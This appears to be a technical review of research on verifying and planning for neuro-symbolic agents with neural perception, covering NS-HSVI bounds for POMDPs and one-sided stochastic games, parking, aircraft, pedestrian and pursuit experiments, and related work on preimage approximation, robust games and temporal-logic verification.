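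Yan and colleagues therefore propose region beliefs, which spread probability evenly over one or more polytopes. These beliefs require an extra restriction on movement, because the probability must stay evenly spread within each polytope after a move. Shifting a polytope or stretching it uniformly keeps the spread even, but stretching one end more than the other generally does not. Updating the beliefs also requires computing intersections and volumes of polytopes.

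The upper bound for region beliefs is approximate in general because, to avoid a large number of intersections, the algorithm compares beliefs only where the most heavily weighted overlapping regions meet. The bound is exact for a belief with a single region but can be too high for one with several, and one move often splits a region between percepts. When the bound is looser, the gap between the upper and lower bounds may close more slowly or not reach the target.

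To compare region beliefs with particle beliefs, the group shifted the positions in the initial belief, as an imprecise measurement would, and averaged the lower bounds of 100 sampled points for each size of shift. Region beliefs gave values at least as high in every case.

### Parking and aircraft results

The group tested a Python prototype on parking and on VCAS, with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.75. Every run finished within an hour.

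| Model | Initial belief | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time (s) | Regions in all α-functions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parking 4×4, no obstacle | 3 particles | 2389.3309 | 2389.3333 | 32.7 | 80,494 |
| Parking 4×4, no obstacle | 1 region | 2047.9992 | 2048.0000 | 99.1 | 36,467 |
| Parking 8×8, obstacles | 3 particles | 343.5969 | 343.5974 | 1,820 | 1,410,799 |
| Parking 8×8, obstacles | 1 region | 343.5964 | 343.5974 | 2,075 | 550,685 |
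| VCAS, 3 actions | 4 particles | −1.2281 | 0 | 228.2 | 154,009 |
| VCAS, 15 actions | 4 particles | −0.6718 | 0 | 183.7 | 32,387 |
| VCAS, 15 actions | 1 region | −0.6133 | 0 | 2,419 | 21,102 |

The parking values follow from simple arithmetic. A vehicle that stays parked earns 1,000 per step, which is worth $1000/(1-0.8)=5000$ after discounting. The value is $5000\times0.8^4=2048$ from four moves away and 2,560 from three. Two particles at three moves and one at four average 2,389.33. On the larger square, 343.5974 is the value of arriving after exactly 12 moves.

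Using more particles did not always take longer. On the larger square, a run with five particles took 1,337 seconds, less than a run with three, because running time depends on which regions the search has to explore. Raising the discount factor generally made runs slower, since distant rewards then count for more.

In the 4-by-4 model with an obstacle, the rewards depend on the true position, and the penalty for a collision was initially 1,000. Under the computed strategy, the vehicle could drive up through the obstacle from some starting positions, because later parking rewards made up for the penalty. When the group raised the penalty to 5,000, all the generated paths avoided the obstacle. Both strategies were near-optimal for their rewards, so a near-optimal strategy is not necessarily safe.

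The aircraft results are less precise than the stated accuracy of 0.1 implies. Seven of the eight VCAS runs ended with gaps between 0.25 and 1.24, and only the region-belief run with three actions, at 0.07, met the target. Some parking gaps also exceed their stated accuracy of 0.001, including the first in the table, at 0.0024. That gap is negligible next to a value of 2,389, but the VCAS gaps are as large as the lower bounds. Yan and colleagues do not explain why these runs missed their targets. The program may have stopped early or applied a looser test than the one in the theorem. The bounds can still be valid, but the optimum is known only to within about 1.2.

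With all 15 accelerations available, the VCAS strategies followed the advisories between 0 and 33 per cent of the time, and average trust was between 1.0 and 1.3 on the four-level scale. These figures don't show that the advice was bad, because each advisory suggests only a few of the 15 accelerations, the model lets the pilot choose any of them, and many strategies can reach the same value. The intruder was always climbing, and every strategy the group examined made the ownship descend, often faster than advised at first and more gently later. An ignored advisory still helps the agent, because it narrows down where the two aircraft might be.

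### The comparison with SARSOP

A vehicle can reach only finitely many positions from a finite set of starting particles in a given number of moves, so an ordinary POMDP solver can handle a particle belief if someone first builds the finite model. The group built two such models for 4-by-4 parking without obstacles and ran SARSOP, one of the fastest point-based solvers, on them. One model contained all positions reachable within four moves and the other all those reachable within six, after which no new positions appear.

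SARSOP was faster, since it doesn't manipulate polytopes. Its results depended heavily on the model, because the four-move version could miss states where the vehicle earns its reward. The group then shifted the particles. SARSOP has no values for positions outside its list, so each shifted particle took the value of the nearest listed position. NS-HSVI had computed values for whole regions, and its lower bounds were equal to or higher than SARSOP's as long as the shifts were small.

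Yan and colleagues write in their introduction that NS-HSVI "consistently yields tighter lower bound values", but they limit this claim to small shifts when they describe the experiment. The test also suits their method, because it evaluates a finite solver at positions the solver was never given. When an agent knows its possible starting positions exactly and the model is small enough to list, SARSOP looks like the better choice.

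### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns the expected reward of a strategy in a mathematical model with one fixed network. It accounts for that network's mistakes within the model, but does not guarantee that the labels are correct. It also does not cover a retrained network, a vehicle that moves differently from the one in the model, or an initial belief that excludes the true position.

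Another way to treat perception errors is to replace the network with a probabilistic summary of its behaviour. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* and analysed the resulting model with PRISM. This avoids computing preimages, but the accuracy of the conclusions depends on how well the summary matches the network. NS-HSVI uses the exact network, which limits the size of the problems it can solve.

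The networks in its experiments had at most 16 hidden neurons each and took two coordinates or three flight variables as input. In her Amsterdam talk *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) describes perception networks that convert "inputs such as images" into percepts, but calls exact preimages "intractable at scale". The method is also limited in the kinds of movement it can handle, so the group left out HorizontalCAS, the counterpart of VCAS that advises on turns.

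### Storing values in neural networks

A different group at Oxford, working with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, used neural networks to make POMDP planning itself scale. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a small network can learn an α-function, which maps each state to a number. It represents a strategy as a finite-network controller, a flowchart in which each node specifies an action and the next node for every observation. Each node also stores a network that estimates the value of starting at that node from any state.

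To train the network for a new node, the method samples states and simulates the node's action from each one. It adds the reward to the discounted value that the next node's network predicts, and fits the new network to these totals. After planning, the agent can discard the networks and follow the flowchart alone. The method needs only a black-box simulator, as You et al. (2026) note in the published version.

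The largest test was a version of RockSample, in which a robot on a 20-by-20 grid uses a noisy sensor to find out which of 20 rocks are worth collecting. The problem has 419 million states. Storing one α-function as a plain list would take at least 3.4 gigabytes at eight bytes per state (You et al. put it above 14), while a network takes under 20 megabytes. With a 24-hour limit, their method earned an average of 12.31, and the next best earned 4.57. On a smaller version with 247,808 states, SARSOP earned more than their method, 19.09 to 17.51, but took over a day to load the model.

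A simulator can contain a perception network of any size, so this approach might work for neuro-symbolic agents whose networks are too large for their preimages to be computed exactly. However, a fitted network can overestimate a plan's value, so the maximum over the stored networks would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

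## 2023 to 2026: games against a better-informed opponent, and attempts to relax the restrictions

In the single-agent aircraft study, the intruder always climbed, whereas a real second pilot makes choices. When two players both make choices and neither sees everything, each has to consider the other's beliefs as well as positions. For example, if two drivers approach a junction and each sees the other through a neural network, the first driver's best action depends on what the second will do. That depends on what the second believes about the first, including what the second thinks the first believes, and so on. Practical algorithms for games with such nested beliefs are lacking, and some key questions are undecidable even for a single agent with partial information.

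### The one-sided game

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, avoid the nesting by hiding information from only one player. Player 1 is a neuro-symbolic agent that knows only its own local state, percepts and past actions. Player 2 sees the exact environment state, player 1's local state and percept, and both players' past actions. The players move at the same time, so player 2 does not see player 1's current choice. The game is zero-sum, and player 1 maximises the discounted reward.

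Player 2 has seen everything that player 1 has seen, so it can repeat player 1's belief calculation. Player 1 does not need to guess what player 2 knows about the state. Player 1's belief is therefore enough to describe the situation for both players.

The model suits problems where a designer wants to assume the worst about the opponent, such as defending a site against an attacker or driving near an unpredictable pedestrian. A fully informed opponent can ignore what it knows and act like a less informed one, so any reward that player 1 can guarantee against a fully informed opponent is also guaranteed against a less informed one. The model is pessimistic, though, because a real pedestrian does not know what a car's network has just reported and does not want to be hit.

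Unlike the 2022 games, a zero-sum game with hidden information and uncountably many states may have no value, because the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee may be less than the lowest payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. Yan and colleagues consider only games that have a value.

### Bounds when every update solves a game

One-sided NS-HSVI keeps the structure of the single-agent algorithm, with a lower bound made of α-functions and an upper bound made of beliefs paired with numbers. But each update must account for an opponent whose action can depend on the hidden state. In principle, this requires minimising over rules that assign action probabilities to each of uncountably many states.

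Yan and colleagues prove that a simpler calculation gives the same answer. Player 1 picks action probabilities $u_1$ and, for each of its actions $a_1$ and each agent state $s_1'$ that might follow, a stored α-function or a mixture of several. In each state $s$, the opponent then picks the single worst action:

$$f(s)=\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}u_1(a_1)\Big[r(s,a_1,a_2)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\alpha^{a_1,s_1'}(s')\Big]$$

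The updated value of a belief is the largest average of $f$ that player 1 can achieve. The maximum is outside the average because player 1 must choose without seeing the state, and the minimum is inside because the opponent sees it.

Suppose an evader starts in position X or Y. From X it can hide in the left room or the hall, and from Y in the right room or the hall. The pursuer searches one of the three places and earns 100 for a capture. If the pursuer knew that the evader was at X, it would search the left room or the hall with equal probability and catch the evader half the time, for a value of 50. If X and Y are equally likely, it should search each place with probability one third, for a value of 33.3. The pursuer should ignore the right room only when the probability of X exceeds two thirds. The value is again a maximum of averages, taken here over three plans worth (33.3, 33.3), (50,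 0) and (0, 50) at X and Y.

For a belief made of particles, the calculation is a linear program. The algorithm uses its solution to compute a new α-function region by region, under much the same assumptions about movement and reward as before. For the upper bound, the algorithm uses another linear program to solve the game with upper-bound values for what comes next, and stores the result with the current belief.

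The search also takes player 1's action probabilities from the upper bound and player 2's from the lower bound, so each player acts on the bound that is optimistic for it. It then moves to the combination of player 1's action and next agent state that contributes most to the remaining gap, weighted by its probability.

Yan and colleagues prove that, for any target accuracy, the search terminates with the true value between the two bounds. As in the single-agent case, the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

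### A pedestrian and an evader

The first test is a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The car's network takes the pedestrian's last two positions relative to the car (four numbers) and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The group trained the network on PIE, a dataset of street video. The car's local state is its speed, from 0 to 30 km/h in steps of 3, and it can brake, accelerate or hold its speed. The pedestrian can cross or turn back, at a running speed of 4.5 metres per second.

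The computed preimages make some sense. A pedestrian who stands still or moves away from the road usually gets the label "unlikely". But the boundaries are irregular, so a grid would fit them badly.

The second test is a pursuit game on a square with sides three units long. The pursuer uses a network with one hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons to perceive which of nine cells it is in, and it cannot observe where the evader is. The pursuer can move in eight directions and the evader in four. Whenever both are actually in the same cell, the pursuer earns a reward of 100 and the game continues. The group trained two networks, a regular one whose preimages consist of 48 polytopes and a less accurate one with 50.

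The Python prototype ran with a limit of two hours, apart from one run with a limit of 15 minutes:

| Game | Initial particles | Discount factor | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time (min) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pursuit | 1 | 0.7 | 5.0653 | 9.1819 | 15 |
| Pursuit | 1 | 0.7 | 5.2798 | 6.6317 | 120 |
| Pursuit | 2 | 0.7 | 4.5299 | 11.570 | 120 |
| Pursuit | 1 | 0.9 | 22.387 | 58.906 | 120 |
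| Pursuit, less accurate network | 1 | 0.99 | 34.973 | 35.972 | 3 |
| Pursuit, two pursuers | 1 | 0.7 | 14.134 | 39.943 | 120 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.7 | 620.54 | 666.67 | 120 |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 0.7 | 526.34 | 666.67 | 120 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.8 | 805.92 | 1000.0 | 120 |

Only the run with the less accurate network finished. The first two rows show that the algorithm completed 169 iterations in the first 15 minutes but only 95 more in the next 105. It slowed because every stored function makes the later linear programs larger.

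The less accurate network made the problem easy because its errors limited the pursuer's moves. The pursuer's available moves depend on the cell it perceives, so that it does not walk off the board. In one simulation, it was in a middle cell but perceived a corner, which ruled out moves it could safely have made. It could then reach fewer regions, which left less to compute, but the evader could wait in a cell the pursuer would never visit.

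Yan and colleagues conclude that worse perception leads to considerably worse performance. The table supports this only indirectly, since no two runs compare the networks at the same discount factor $\beta$. Multiplying each value by $1-\beta$ roughly corrects for this by giving a weighted average reward per step. That average is at least 2.2 for the regular network at $\beta = 0.9$ and about 0.35 for the less accurate one at $\beta = 0.99$.

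The model description for the pedestrian example gives a penalty of 200 for a crash and no other reward, but the bounds match a reward of 200 for every step without a crash. The two versions rank strategies identically. In all three runs the upper bound stayed at its initial value, the reward for never crashing. The group says it chose starting beliefs from which an optimal car should be able to avoid a crash, so the upper bound may already have been exact.

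The lower bound is the one that matters for safety, but it is too loose to rule out a crash. With one particle and a discount factor of 0.7, it is 46 below the maximum. A one-step crash five steps from the start, after about a second and a half, reduces the discounted return by only $200\times0.7^5=33.6$.

In simulations with a pedestrian who always crosses, the car stayed safe when its network recognised the intention early. From another starting point, the network recognised it much later, and the group could not find a strategy that was always safe. Late recognition is a plausible cause, but the unfinished computation could also have contributed.

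Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow, which they blame on the growing linear programs, the branching that randomised strategies cause and "expensive polyhedral operations". They present it as a baseline for measuring later improvements, and suggest merging neighbouring polytopes or using Monte Carlo planning, which samples possible futures. The finite-state method they built on, by Karel Horák and co-authors, is also slow, and its experiments had a limit of ten hours.

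### Choosing moves during play

The bounds estimate the game's value, but a player also needs a way to choose moves. Storing a complete strategy, with an action for every possible history, would take a lot of memory. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) instead compute each move when the player needs it, by solving one linear program.

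The method adapts continual resolving, which the poker program DeepStack uses to solve a new part of the game at every turn. DeepStack has to estimate how much the opponent could earn in each situation. The method replaces those estimates with the lower bound from NS-HSVI.

Player 1 keeps a belief and one α-function, which acts as a floor: it gives a minimum expected reward for every position in the belief. At each turn, player 1 does the following:

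1. Find action probabilities that keep the expected reward at or above the floor at every position in the belief, whatever the opponent does.
2. Draw an action from these probabilities and play it.
3. Observe the new local state and percept, and take the matching floor for the next turn from the solution of the linear program.
4. Update the belief.

The floor is needed because several strategies can be equally good on average over the belief, and some of them would give up reward that the player was relying on when choosing an earlier move.

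To update its belief with Bayes' rule, player 1 needs the probabilities of the opponent's hidden actions, which it doesn't know. In the finite-state method by Horák and co-authors, the true state can drop out of the belief, and the belief may even become empty. Yan and colleagues have player 1 assume that the opponent picks every action with equal probability. This assumption is usually wrong, but it rules out no action, so the true state always stays in the belief.

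The guarantee holds even if player 1's belief has the wrong probabilities, because the floor applies separately at every position in the belief, not just on average. Player 1 may then prepare for the wrong positions, but its expected reward from the true position still cannot fall below the floor there. At the start of the game both players know the correct belief, and averaging the first floor over it gives exactly the lower bound. Player 1 therefore earns at least the lower bound in expectation, against any opponent.

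Player 2 sees the whole state but not player 1's belief. It keeps an inferred belief, which is what player 1 would believe if player 1 knew player 2's computed strategy. Player 2 then solves a linear program based on the upper bound, which keeps player 1's expected reward from exceeding that bound. If NS-HSVI has reduced the gap between its bounds to $\varepsilon$, both strategies are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from the initial belief. But player 2 does not take full advantage of an opponent who plays badly.

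The group tested the method on the pursuit game with a discount factor of 0.7 and obtained lower and upper bounds of 5.0699 and 6.0665. The gap is about a fifth of the lower bound, so the guarantee is loose. The pursuer had a positive probability of eventually catching the evader, and it tended to move towards the possible evader positions with the highest bounds. At one point the pursuer's belief included a position that was missing from the evader's inferred belief, which can happen because the two players update on different assumptions.

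Yan and colleagues call the method efficient, but they do not report solving times for the linear programs or compare the method with any other. They acknowledge that assuming actions are equally likely can add many positions to the belief and make the programs large. For example, if an evader has four moves, one possible position can become four in a single step.

In her May 2025 talk reviewing the research, Kwiatkowska cited no paper on neuro-symbolic games published after 2024. Later work has relaxed several of the restrictions, but mostly one at a time and in other kinds of model.

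### Approximate preimages for larger networks

Exact preimages take a lot of computation in larger networks, so *PREMAP* (2024), from Kwiatkowska's group and collaborators, computes an inner or outer approximation instead. It works backwards through the network to find linear functions that bound the output from below or above. Wherever a lower bound satisfies the condition for a label, the output does too, so those inputs form a polytope inside the preimage. An upper bound similarly gives a polytope that contains the preimage.

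The toy network from the first section outputs B when $h=\max(x-1,0)$ exceeds 0.5, that is, for $x>1.5$. For inputs from 0 to 3, the straight line $2x/3$ lies on or above $h$. If we use the line in place of $h$, the condition becomes $x>0.75$, which covers every input that gives B but also some that don't. If we split the inputs at $x=1$, where the unit switches on, $h$ is linear on each side and the calculation gives 1.5 exactly. *PREMAP* likewise splits regions until the approximation is good enough, and we can stop it at any time.

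On a vehicle-parking network with four labels, computing exact preimages took 3,111 to 3,207 seconds. Computing inner approximations took a little over one second and covered 92 to 96 per cent of the exact region, using 3 or 4 polytopes instead of 7 to 20. A successor, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), improves how the method chooses splits and extends it to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The extended method can certify image classifiers against patch attacks, which alter one block of pixels.

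This work analyses neural perception, but it contains no game and computes no strategies. Inputs that lie between the inner approximations have no certain label, so if the method were used inside NS-HSVI, a valid lower bound would have to allow for every percept that the network might output there. The same is true of the ambiguous cubes of a grid, though the uncertain region can be much smaller here.

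### Uncertain and unknown probabilities

All the group's models need exact probabilities, for example that a vehicle slips with probability 0.2. In practice, engineers estimate such numbers from limited data. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Angel He and Parker, 2026) lets each probability lie anywhere in an interval. Of the two, only Parker is among the five researchers who wrote the neuro-symbolic work. The games in this paper have finitely many states and no neural perception.

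The method adds an imaginary player, nature, who picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. Suppose a move succeeds with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and success is worth 10 and failure 0. Nature picks 0.7, so the move is worth 7. In a zero-sum game, nature picks the probabilities that are worst for player 1, which are also the best for player 2. The algorithm finds these probabilities for each pair of actions, then solves the usual matrix game.

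When the players have separate goals, nature minimises their total reward, and the solution must remain an equilibrium for every allowed choice of probabilities. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if each choice of probabilities has an equilibrium of its own.

He and Parker built the method into PRISM-games. Zero-sum verification took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities, and it handled models with more than two million states within two hours. On the largest ALOHA model it was slightly faster, taking 4,261 seconds compared with 4,670 for exact probabilities, because the values converged in fewer iterations. When the players had separate goals, the largest models solved within two hours had about 400,000 states.

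In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), He and Parker learn the intervals by playing the game. A central learner controls both players, counts what follows each pair of actions and keeps a set of probabilities that fit the data. It steers play towards the combinations it has seen least. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the learner returns an approximate equilibrium or correctly reports that no exact one exists. If an exact equilibrium exists, the total reward of the returned strategies is close to that of the best equilibrium.

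Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of sample runs needed grows as

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2H^4|S|^2|A|}{p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ limits the size of a reward, $H$ is the number of steps per run, $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the states and joint actions, and $p_{\text{reach}}$ measures how easily the learner can reach the rarest relevant combination. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 16. These games also have finitely many states and no neural perception, and the bound is useless for a continuous space because $|S|$ would be infinite.

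### Discounted reward and temporal logic

The discounting that helps the neuro-symbolic algorithms terminate also makes future crashes count for little. With a discount factor of 0.7, the pedestrian model's penalty of 200 shrinks to 0.16 for a crash at step 20. Under a temporal-logic requirement such as "the car never hits the pedestrian", a crash at step 20 is as much a violation as one at step 1, and no reward can offset it.

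Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify requirements of this kind for several agents at once. None of the three researchers belongs to the group of five. The agents' neural networks are policies that turn observations directly into actions and can remember earlier observations, with no separate perception network that passes symbols to explicit rules.

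Unlike Akintunde and colleagues' method, Hosseini and colleagues' method sometimes needs no limit on the number of steps. One of their procedures looks for a path that returns to an earlier state, since the system could then repeat the loop forever. Another looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. For requirements with a step limit, their method was up to ten times faster than previous methods.

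However, their environment has no probabilities, only a set of possible next states, and the method checks already trained policies. It can prove that a policy never crashes in that model, but it can't find the strategy with the lowest chance of crashing when some risk is unavoidable.

Kwiatkowska's talk also describes a planner by Sheng and co-authors for robots moving through crowds. It predicts pedestrians' paths with a learned model, uses statistics to estimate how wrong the predictions might be, and blocks actions that would make the risk too high. The user sets the required probability of safety directly, so they don't have to find a large enough crash penalty.
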